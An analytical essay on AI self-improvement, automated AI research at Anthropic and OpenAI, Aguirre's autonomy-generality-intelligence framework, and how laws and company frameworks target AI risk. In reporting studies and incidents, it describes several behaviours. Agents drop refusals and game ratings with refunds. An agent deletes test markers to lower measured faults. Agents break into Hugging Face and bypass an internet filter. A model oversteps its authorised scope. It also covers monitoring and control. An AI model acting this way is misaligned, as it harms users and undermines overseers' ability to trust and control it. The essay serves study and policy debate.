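Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents lose their safety training as they get better at ordinary work. They studied changes to four parts of an agent: the model's weights, its memory of past tasks, its tools, and its workflow, meaning the steps it follows and how it combines several attempts.

The table shows how agents that had improved themselves on harmless coding problems responded to requests for harmful code. The last column shows the effect of adding a short instruction, such as one telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules.

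| | Before | After self-improvement | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The agent in the memory test had only collected notes on solving programming problems, and its weights had not changed. Its refusals fell by 45 percentage points, but successful attacks rose by only 20, so many of its new failures to refuse were harmless in practice.

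The improved workflow may have refused less often simply because it made three attempts at each problem and kept the best, without the model becoming any more willing to do harm. Shao and colleagues found that the workflow tended to select detailed answers, including harmful ones. If each attempt has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the agent refuses only when all three are refusals, it will refuse 0.363³, or about 4.8%, of requests. That is close to the measured 5.6%, although three attempts by the same model are not really independent.

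Self-improvement that changed models' weights also made them less safe. One model, which invented coding problems and trained on its attempts to solve them, became gradually less safe over 200 training steps. After training itself, a computer-use agent no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing sites. The models' own training data contained nothing openly harmful, unlike the bad examples that researchers deliberately chose for the emergent misalignment experiments. This makes the result more worrying for a company that means well. But ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals too, so testing whether self-improvement is worse would require comparing it with the same amount of training directed by people.

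Memory could also cause a sudden failure. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved well for more than 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, got a high rating, and started using refunds to win good ratings. A safety check at round 50 would have missed the problem. In another test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 case histories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. One medical agent with such a history told a person who had been shot to try deep breathing. On average, the models acted against the interests of users or owners in 71.8% of these cases, and in none of them without the memories. The histories were designed to tempt the models, so the 71.8% doesn't estimate how often this would happen in real use.

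Agents were also bad at judging tools they found online. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software, and even the most careful of six models refused only 7.3% of the copies. It refused 69% when told to check for danger first. In a separate test, agents wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one, and on average 65.5% of the riskier tasks went wrong. These failures are harder to attribute to self-improvement, because an agent that wrote the code from scratch might make the same mistakes.

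All these experiments used models that are now old, and most measured whether an agent would help with a harmful request or make a careless mistake. They are good evidence that self-improvement can raise the risk of misuse and accidents, but they don't test whether an agent would resist people who tried to correct it.

### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Building a successor is the more powerful form of self-improvement, and Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on it. In September 2026, it released an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while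 a person supervises.

Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, where an AI system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and then build, test and release the solution by itself.

"Leads" therefore overstates the role of a system that works under supervision on tasks it is given. Anthropic also produced the ratings itself, using its own models and drawing on Slack messages and other internal records. A model might overrate work like its own, and written records may leave out the judgement a researcher used before writing anything down. The scale came from Epoch AI, which had rated more than sixty research tasks from 0 to 5 and called its list a first attempt. Using an outside scale makes results easier to compare between companies, but it doesn't make the ratings independent.

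The share of the work that Claude led also doesn't measure how much faster research became. If that 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The real figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or lower, because people have to check its work.

People are already the slow part of the process. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If they never had to wait, they could do up to five times as much in the same session. The Decoder reports that human review of code has also become a bottleneck at the company. This dependence on people is a safeguard, but the company would work much faster without it.

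Software already does most of the checking of Anthropic's AI agents. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor screened more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. Mint adds that a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. The low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses actions it should block, and we can't tell which from these numbers alone.

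### How much faster is the research?

Staff give the highest estimates. In informal Slack polls, some Anthropic employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Such impressions are unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had found that answers to similar surveys were badly calibrated.

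Anthropic's official estimates are much lower. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but did not believe it was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, also reported that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the pace.

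In November, METR published the first detailed outside estimate. Its researchers had worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The company gave them information about its training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. They concluded that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it considered that share very uncertain. It did not think growth in computing power explained the change.

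METR's finding is compatible with Anthropic's, though the two seem to conflict. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made research about 1.8 times as fast, just short of a doubling. At the top of METR's range, the same 80% share would make it 2.6 times as fast.

METR's estimate may be too high, because the index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. But further automation could soon make the estimate too low. Outsiders can't check the calculation properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic,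 defended the cuts by arguing that the details would show competitors how to go faster. That is a sensible reason to keep them secret, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

Even a confirmed doubling would not show that an intelligence explosion had begun. In the feedback model, that depends on whether each gain makes the next one come sooner, which a single comparison between two periods can't show. Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves.

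### Interns and rejected papers

OpenAI announced in September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The company says people still set the research priorities.

Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Since this counts only successes, the system must have completed an even smaller share of all attempts alone. If it had succeeded at 60% of its attempts, for example, it would have finished fewer than 30% without help. The amount of help also matters, since a one-minute correction is very different from a researcher rescuing a failed experiment. OpenAI itself defined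 the milestone and decided that it had been reached.

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on less clearly defined work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished projects intended for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both resulting papers. A second attempt at one of the projects, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result.

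Two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors may have been hard to please because they had their own ideas about how to answer the questions, though they were also best able to spot a weak answer. The result fits the other evidence fairly well. Agents are good at writing code and running experiments, but less good at deciding which experiments are worth running or whether the results mean anything. If that persists, the work left to humans will remain a bottleneck.

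That weakness may not last. Claude's share of "led" work rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, and newer models than the ones Kirgis and colleagues tested are already in use. According to McCandlish's summary, METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but expected that the pace could by default increase further.

### Agents that repair other agents

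Automated research can also make AI safer. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that automated researchers had reduced all ten of the alignment failures they were assigned. An alignment failure occurs when a model behaves contrary to its developers' intentions, for example by misleading a user. If automated researchers can reliably find such fixes, safety research could speed up along with the rest of AI research.

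The value of the result depends on how well the tests captured the faults. An agent can lower the measured rate of a fault without removing the fault, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did when it deleted the markers. The most convincing check would be new tests written by people and not shown to the agents. Success with ten known failures also doesn't show whether agents can discover a failure that nobody has thought to measure, which is probably the more dangerous kind.

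Safety work accounted for only about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July, according to Reuters. For research carried out by AI, the share was about 12%. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally.

### Which parts of the loop still need people?

An AI system that fully improved itself would choose a research question, run the experiments, train a successor, decide whether the successor was better, and hand the work over to it. Experimental agents can improve their own scaffolds in a similar way, using tests and selection rules that people wrote. At the leading companies, AI does much of the experimental work, while people still choose the main goals and supervise the results. No AI system yet seems able to build a stronger model without human help.

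The evidence is better for the small loop than for the large one. Zhang and colleagues released the code for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and Shao and colleagues did the same for their safety tests, so other researchers can repeat the work. Anthropic's 26%, OpenAI's intern and the ten reduced alignment failures are all self-reported. METR's estimate is more independent, but it relies on data that Anthropic supplied and mostly kept private.

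These companies have reason to exaggerate their progress to attract investors, and to understate it to avoid attention from regulators. METR could help by repeating its measurement every few months with the same method. If the pace rose from twice the old rate to three times and then five, with the same number of researchers and no unusual growth in computing power, that would be much stronger evidence of a self-sustaining loop than any company's announcement.

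## Is the combination more dangerous than any single property?

The agents that now help build their successors are autonomous, competent in many fields and very capable, so it is hard to tell which of these properties makes them dangerous. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the worst dangers come from the "triple intersection" of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks).

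When he wrote, only people had this combination. He thinks a machine with it could replace people entirely instead of helping them. In one of his examples, a crime syndicate uses such a system to hack, impersonate, spy on and blackmail thousands of victims at once. With a chatbot, the syndicate would still need criminals to carry out each crime. A hacking program couldn't impersonate anyone, and a clumsy agent would probably get caught. The system in the example does what its owners want, so the combination can be dangerous even in a system that stays under control.

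### Proteins, lawn mowers and cars

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) use Aguirre's diagram in the Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They give three examples of systems that lack at least one of the properties:

- AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has high intelligence in one field but little autonomy or generality.
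- A robotic lawn mower has high autonomy but little generality or intelligence.
- A hypothetical self-driving car that outperforms every human driver has high autonomy and intelligence but little generality.

They consider the first two easy to control and say the car would pose a negligible risk of loss of control. They say systems with all three properties are the hardest to control.

The car would still not be completely safe. A faulty update sent to a million cars could kill thousands of people in a day, even if no car resisted correction. The car might also need more generality than the example assumes. Aguirre notes that driving is nominally a narrow task, but doing it reliably enough takes extensive knowledge of the real world. A car that beats every human driver may have to understand a police officer's gestures or guess that a child will follow a ball into the road. It would still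 know far less than an agent that can write software, move money and deceive people.

All three examples are fairly easy cases because each system almost completely lacks something. They don't help much with an agent that is moderately good at a moderate number of things.

### Do the dangers add up or multiply?

The table gives four imaginary systems invented scores from 0 to 1 and combines the scores in three ways. The last column shows how many scores are above 0.5.

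| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Sum | Product | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive expert chatbot | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.081 | 2 |
| General expert agent | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.729 | 3 |
| Unsupervised chess program | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.081 | 2 |
| Passive virology tool | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.009 | 1 |

The agent is about 1.4 times as dangerous as the chatbot if we add the scores, and nine times as dangerous if we multiply them.

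Adding the scores assumes that an increase in one property adds the same danger whatever the others are. Raising autonomy from 0.1 to 0.9 would add 0.8 to any system's score, whether the system was general-purpose or could only play chess. This is hard to believe, since letting a chess program choose its own moves does no harm.

Multiplying the scores makes the effect of each property proportional to the others, so a system that scores zero on one of them is rated as posing no danger. This makes sense for a takeover that requires broad knowledge, great skill and freedom to act, but a system with no autonomy can still help someone poison people. The product would be the chance of meeting all three requirements only if each score were the independent probability of meeting one, and the scores are not probabilities.

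The factor of nine also depends on the chatbot's autonomy score. If that score were 0.3 instead of 0.1, because people often act on the chatbot's advice, the agent would be rated only three times as dangerous. No measurement shows which score is right. Published scales, such as the one from A.0 to A.5, rank systems but don't establish that each step is the same size. If each step meant ten times as much freedom to act, adding two steps would multiply that freedom by a hundred.

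Both rules also leave out the route to harm. For misuse, we might drop autonomy and multiply only generality and intelligence, which gives both the chatbot and the agent 0.81. If we add the original products for loss of control, with equal weight, the chatbot scores 0.891 and the agent 1.539. On these scores, the agent is nine times as dangerous as the chatbot through loss of control but about 1.7 times as dangerous overall.

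Neither rule accounts for the possibility that generality sometimes makes a system safer. The selling program in the 2010 flash crash responded only to trading volume. A more general system might have detected that prices were implausible and stopped selling.

### Why the evidence can't settle it

An experiment could test whether the effects of capability and autonomy add or multiply. Researchers could put a weaker and a stronger model in a simulated company network, each with and without a human approving every step, and count how often each completes an attack nobody requested. For example, the weaker model might do so in 1% of runs with approval and 3% without, and the stronger one in 5% with approval. Without approval, the stronger model should then reach 7% if the effects add and 15% if they multiply.

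Existing tests don't fit this design. The closest may be the chemistry tests by Lee and colleagues, in which one scaffold greatly weakened GPT-5.2's refusals of direct requests but not GPT-6-Luna's. This is evidence against scaffolds adding the same amount of risk to every model. It doesn't suggest that they add more risk to newer models, since the newer model resisted better.

Testing all three properties together would take at least eight systems, one for each combination of high and low scores. Some of these systems would have to differ only in generality, and such pairs are scarce. Even a clear result would cover only simulated attacks or bad answers, and the same pattern might not hold for a catastrophe.

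### The virology exception

Aguirre sorts AI systems into five tiers, mainly by counting how many of the three properties are strong, and would make developers more liable for systems that are strong in all three. A narrow, passive expert in virology is strong in only one, which puts it in the second-lowest tier, though he says in a footnote that it should probably go in a higher one.

This exception is reasonable, but it shows that the three properties describe only how much a system can do and how freely, and leave out what it does. In the table, the chess program gets the same total as the chatbot under all three rules, although only the chatbot could help someone make a poison.

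Counting properties also ranks real systems strangely. Aguirre's count puts MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself several board and video games, in a higher tier than GPT-4, a chatbot that can discuss chemistry. He lists MuZero as strong in both generality and intelligence, and GPT-4 as strong in generality but not in autonomy or intelligence.

Giving more weight to dangerous fields would not fix the scheme. If virology counted 100 times as much as an ordinary field, the virology tool's product would rise from 0.009 to 0.9, above the agent's 0.729, but the agent would deserve the same weight if it knew as much virology. A general scoring of designs can't show how much better the tool is or who can get it, because those facts depend on the particular system.

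The best defence of Aguirre's scheme is that it mainly concerns loss of control, and that a few fields need separate treatment because of misuse. These exceptions then barely weaken his main claim, but the scheme is no longer a complete ranking of dangerous AI.

### Properties that rise together

An AI system can have either generality or agency without the other. Early chatbots were general but passive, while AlphaGo acted to win but could only play Go. This suggests that developers could keep the two properties separate if they wanted to.

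The leading developers are building systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre describes companies moving from assistants towards autonomous, expert-level, general-purpose agents. There are clear commercial reasons for this, since a general system can be sold in every industry and an autonomous one can do a whole job instead of helping an employee with it. The Singapore Consensus reports that leading systems have become more autonomous, general and intelligent, and that their use in crimes such as automated cyberattacks has also grown. Because all three properties increased together, we can't tell from this trend which of them helped criminals most. Wider use of AI may also have contributed.

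Aguirre warns that pushing hard on one property tends to increase the others. For example, it may be difficult to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. His definition of strong autonomy therefore includes systems that people can *easily make* autonomous. By that standard, a leading model in a chat window probably already counts as autonomous, because adding a scaffold takes little effort. The passive expert chatbot in the table would then be rarer than it seems. Aguirre suggests building one by training a model with little ability to plan ahead, or by designing an oracle that avoids questions about what to do.

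People can also give a passive system autonomy if they stop questioning it. Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose AI system consistently gives good advice, faster and in more detail than anyone can examine. Eventually the executive still formally approves every decision, but their only job is to click "yes, go ahead".

Removing one property is a less dependable safety measure if the property can be restored later. A company might limit a model's autonomy today and lift the limit next year, when the model is more reliable and competitors' models no longer ask for approval. Limits on generality may be harder to undo in a model that never learned the missing skills, but a scaffold could connect it to other models that have them.

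### Is self-improvement a fourth property?

Aguirre treats self-improvement separately from his three axes, as a feedback cycle with several stages. Success in AI attracts money for better hardware over several years, AI systems help people develop new models over a year or two, and AI systems write tools for themselves in days or weeks. In the last stage, which he judged not yet possible in 2025, AI systems improve themselves without human help.

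One reason to leave self-improvement off the diagram is that it describes how fast the other properties change. An AI system that improves itself only at playing Go poses no threat. The danger depends on which abilities improve, how much and how fast.

Whether the dangers add or multiply also affects how fast the combined risk grows. If a system scores 0.5 on all three properties and each score rises by 10% with every new version, each will be about 0.81 after five versions. The sum of the scores will have risen by about 61%, but their product will have more than quadrupled. If the dangers multiply, modest progress on every property at once is much more worrying than it looks on any single scale.

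However, a rate doesn't capture what a system can change about itself. Two agents could have identical scores today, but only an agent that can edit its scaffold can remove its own safeguards. In that sense, permission to modify itself is a property the system already has, and a form of autonomy.

It therefore seems best to split self-improvement into two parts, counting the system's permission to change itself under autonomy and treating the resulting growth in ability as a rate. Adding self-improvement as a fourth score would count the permission twice and still not show how quickly the system was changing.

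Aguirre's argument depends heavily on how fast AI improves. He accepts that there is a case that people could manage autonomous, general-purpose systems at the level of human experts, since the world already contains many clever people with plans of their own. But he argues that AI would not stay at that level, because developers and users would compete for something better and the systems could help design it. Someone who doubts that AI will improve rapidly therefore has less reason to fear the triple intersection, though such systems could still cause mass unemployment or concentrate power.

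### What each ranking takes for granted

Yoshua Bengio ranks agency as the most dangerous property, but his argument also depends on a combination of properties. He would restrict two of his three "pillars of agency", goals and affordances, and keep the third, intelligence. Aguirre would be much less worried by a system that lacked even one of his three properties.

Aguirre and Bengio could disagree about a passive system with a hidden goal. Aguirre's scheme would rate it low on autonomy, but Bengio would still worry that it could use its answers to steer people. Anyone who ranks agency first must believe that goals are the main source of danger and that a system with goals can do serious harm even when its direct powers are limited. The remedy also depends on building useful AI without goals, which nobody has yet shown to be possible.

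On a simpler version of the combination view, an AI system needs only broad knowledge of the world and agency to threaten humanity by itself. A powerful agent that knows only board games cannot plan a takeover, and a knowledgeable system with no aims has no reason to. Access to the world may be a third requirement, since even a brilliant general agent would struggle to escape if it could output only noughts-and-crosses moves. This view depends on the premise that neither knowledge nor agency is enough alone, which is plausible for a takeover but not for misuse, because the person asking for help can supply the aims.

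Those who follow I. J. Good and Eliezer Yudkowsky have a reason to rank self-improvement as the most dangerous property. If one system is an eighth as dangerous as another but its danger doubles every three months, it will catch up in nine months if the other's danger stays the same, so present differences between designs would soon hardly matter. This ranking assumes that improvement continues for long enough, that greater ability brings greater power in the world, and that people don't stop the process. Estimates of the returns to AI research leave the first assumption very uncertain.

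The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree most with the second premise. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and other powerful technologies that took time to change society. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates the argument that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Before a model can have these effects, companies have to turn it into a product and users have to learn how to use it. Organisations and laws may also have to change. Each step gives people a chance to limit the harm.

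Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI system's design matters less than the permissions, institutions and defences around it. They think self-improvement will not lead to superintelligence, because a system can't remove outside bottlenecks by improving its own design. They also think people can control AI without first giving it the right values, and that controlling it this way doesn't look especially hard.

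The break-in at Hugging Face is a problem for their claim about deployment, because OpenAI's agents harmed another company during a test, before anyone had released them as a product. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the isolation around the agents failed, which supports their emphasis on outside controls. But that failure also suggests that such controls are harder to get right than they expect. The Singapore Consensus adds that developers use their most capable models internally at an early stage, including to build new ones, without outside oversight. AI research is therefore one use to which many of the usual delays don't apply.

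Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) argues that both predictions have already failed or soon will. The study comparing AI systems with professional canvassers is some evidence about persuasion, but it is not decisive, because giving to charity costs donors money but may still be what they want.

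The same reply names biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk, and slow adoption may offer less protection there. A hospital might take years to approve a new AI system, train its staff and change its procedures. A group planning an attack could skip those steps, although it would still need materials and laboratory skill. If attackers adopt AI faster than hospitals and vaccine makers do, the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe could make the danger worse.

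## Which properties do laws and company safety policies single out?

A rule that covers some AI systems and exempts others implies a view about which are more dangerous. It may cover a system because of its design, its capability, the computing power used to train it, or the job people give it. Lawmakers have mostly chosen computing power and use, while AI companies have mostly chosen capability. Many of these rules mention autonomy, but very few use it as the main criterion.

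### General-purpose models in EU law

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models and for risky uses of AI. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video, and if training it took more than 10^23 operations (single calculations, such as adding two numbers). This test is only a guide. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes an official example of a model that doesn't count because it can only transcribe speech.

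Every developer of a general-purpose model must follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Most must also document the model and explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it, although developers of free, open-source models may be exempt. These duties would do little to prevent a catastrophe. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the open-source exemption doesn't cover them. Their developers must test the models, including by attacking them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. The law presumes systemic risk once training exceeds 10^25 operations. The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission, and can argue that the model is less capable than the presumption implies.

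The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act are the model's size, training data, training computation, types of input and output, capabilities, and number of business and individual users. Capabilities include autonomy and access to tools, which the Commission says can be decisive, although the Act does not treat agents as a separate category. The stricter rules therefore apply to a passive model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations unless its developer persuades the Commission otherwise, but they apply to an agent trained with 5 × 10^24 only if the Commission designates it.

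Computing power is a particularly poor measure of how changes after training affect a model's danger. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model trained with 10^25. Adding a scaffold uses no training computation. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. Either change could make a model much more dangerous while staying far below the limit.

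### What developers have to look for

Developers can meet the stricter duties by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, they must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale hacking
- harmful manipulation.

Loss of control is the only one of the four risks that is mainly about what a model might do against people's wishes. The Code defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists self-improvement and the autonomous creation of other AI systems among its possible causes. A longer list of causes covers 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and circumstances. It includes operating autonomously and automating AI research, but also handling images and having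 many users. The Code doesn't weight the items on this list or rank autonomy above the others.

Two of its rules do depend on a model's design. Developers must test a model with scaffolds and tools like those they expect customers to use, which should catch some of the failures that testing the chatbot alone would miss. They can also do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, but only if they know of no difference in its tools or permissions that could materially raise the risk. A company that gave last year's chatbot a web browser and a bank account could not claim this exemption on unchanged test scores alone.

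Deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the type of harm. Developers have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious hacking breach (including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage), and ten days for a death. These deadlines make more sense as a ranking by how fast the harm could spread than by severity alone, since a death gets more time than a breach.

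### Rules about use

The AI Act's "high-risk" rules cover certain uses in eight areas, including critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement, so they can apply to a system that is narrow, passive and cheap to train. A small program that scores job applicants may need activity logs and human oversight, which the rules don't require for a far more capable chess program. The rules address harms that a computing threshold would miss, but most of these are unfair or unsafe decisions about individuals, not catastrophes.

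The Act's bans also apply to practices, such as social scoring and harmful manipulation. It doesn't ban any design for being too autonomous or too general. Aguirre considers it a serious flaw that the Act doesn't treat artificial general intelligence or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk. He also objects to its exemption for military AI.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which states that late technical standards made compliance harder than expected. The high-risk rules now start in December 2027 for the listed uses and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendment also narrows the definition of "safety component". A program whose only purpose is convenience or efficiency does not have a safety function merely because it runs inside a regulated machine. The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models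 began in August 2026. The EU is therefore enforcing its rules on general-purpose models before most of its rules on narrow systems, but this is because the standards were late, not because its view of the danger changed.

### US state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. It places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Revenue measures a developer's ability to pay for compliance rather than the danger of its models, so a small company with an equally dangerous model has fewer duties.

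The California law takes autonomy into account in its definition of catastrophic risk. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, and the model must contribute in one of three ways. It can give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evade the control of its developer or user, or commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A passive model could meet the definition by helping to make a weapon, but an assistant's hacking would not count if its user approved every step.

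New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Colorado's 2024 AI law, whose start date legislators later postponed, instead covered systems that help make important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans or housing, regardless of how much computing power went into them.

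### What the companies watch for

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain capability thresholds. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries below come from the versions in use in November 2025, as listed by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its own.

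| | Misuse | AI research | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking | Helping each researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would; at a higher level, fully automated research | No threshold, but the company studies "long-range autonomy" |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Known and new chemical and biological weapons | Automating or greatly speeding up the work of top research teams | Only combined with heavy reliance on the system, sensitive access and some ability to act covertly |
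| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction; hacking; manipulation | Much faster AI progress; automating a research team's work | No threshold, but one for reasoning and stealth that could undermine human control |

All three companies treat automated AI research as dangerous enough to need its own threshold. OpenAI's higher level is the most precise. A model would reach it by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. The doubling of pace that METR estimated at Anthropic would fall well short of this.

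OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all used to have a threshold for autonomy as such, but none of them does now. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, tracked "model autonomy". Anthropic had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and keep running without help, and Google DeepMind had one for models that could acquire resources to run more copies of themselves. Later versions dropped these thresholds or replaced them, mostly with ones about AI research. One good reason is that autonomy does little harm without some other ability. A less flattering explanation is that the companies had begun to sell autonomy, and a threshold that every new product crossed would have been awkward for them.

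Anthropic's sabotage threshold comes closest to singling out a combination of properties. It applies to a system that people rely on heavily, that can reach sensitive assets, and that has at least a moderate ability to pursue goals by itself and hide what it is doing. The first two conditions depend on how people use the model, so the company could in principle bring it back below the threshold by removing some of its access, without changing its weights.

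A threshold also matters less if crossing it doesn't pause development. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic's rewritten framework had dropped the company's pledge to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Whether Anthropic pauses may therefore depend on its competitors as well as on the model.

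### What the companies actually paused

In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company paused for two weeks some of the training that prepared its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training got round an internet filter, OpenAI promised to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

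This pause singled out models that combined high capability with access to tools, while weaker models could keep using tools. The wording leaves unclear whether the strongest models could still be trained without tools, and press reports treated the pause as a general one on training. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. That decision was based on the model's propensity, since OpenAI could presumably have released a more obedient model with the same skills.

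In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic instead announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A training environment is the simulated or real setting in which a model practises tasks, so the pause targeted where the models were acting and what they were practising, while the same models stayed in use elsewhere.

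The "Pacing the Frontier" letter focused on automated AI development, which neither company had singled out in its pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar case in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating internationally, but Anthropic committed only to the evaluators.

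Companies sensibly paused the activities that had just gone wrong, so the pauses are weak evidence of what they fear most. It is obvious what to switch off when an agent breaks out of a test, but not when AI gradually takes on a larger share of research, and pausing that increase would hurt the company much more.

### Making developers pay for the triple intersection

Aguirre would base the law on a system's design, imposing strict liability on anyone who creates or runs a system that is highly autonomous, general and capable. If such a system deleted a hospital's records, the hospital would only have to show that the system caused the damage, whereas ordinary liability usually requires showing that somebody was careless. US law already applies strict liability to explosives and wild animals. Everyone responsible for the system would be liable for the whole harm and would have to divide the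 cost among themselves. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence and, in the worst cases, could face criminal charges.

A developer could return to ordinary liability through one of several "safe harbours" by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, used little computing power, or was reliably safe and controllable. Credible estimates are enough to show low computing power, but the other claims require a safety case, a documented argument that an agency or approved auditor accepts. A system counts as passive only if its ability to act would stay very limited "even under modest modification". A leading chatbot would probably fail that test, since anyone can add a scaffold that lets it act.

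The incentive is attractive because a company could escape the liability by leaving out one property, without waiting for a regulator to write detailed standards. But a company can't pay more than it has, so a firm worth $500 billion that risks causing $5 trillion of damage stands to lose only a tenth of that amount. Liability is also little use after a catastrophe that destroys the courts. Aguirre accepts that it is unsuited to the largest risks. He would let judges order dangerous projects to stop, and would later add licences.

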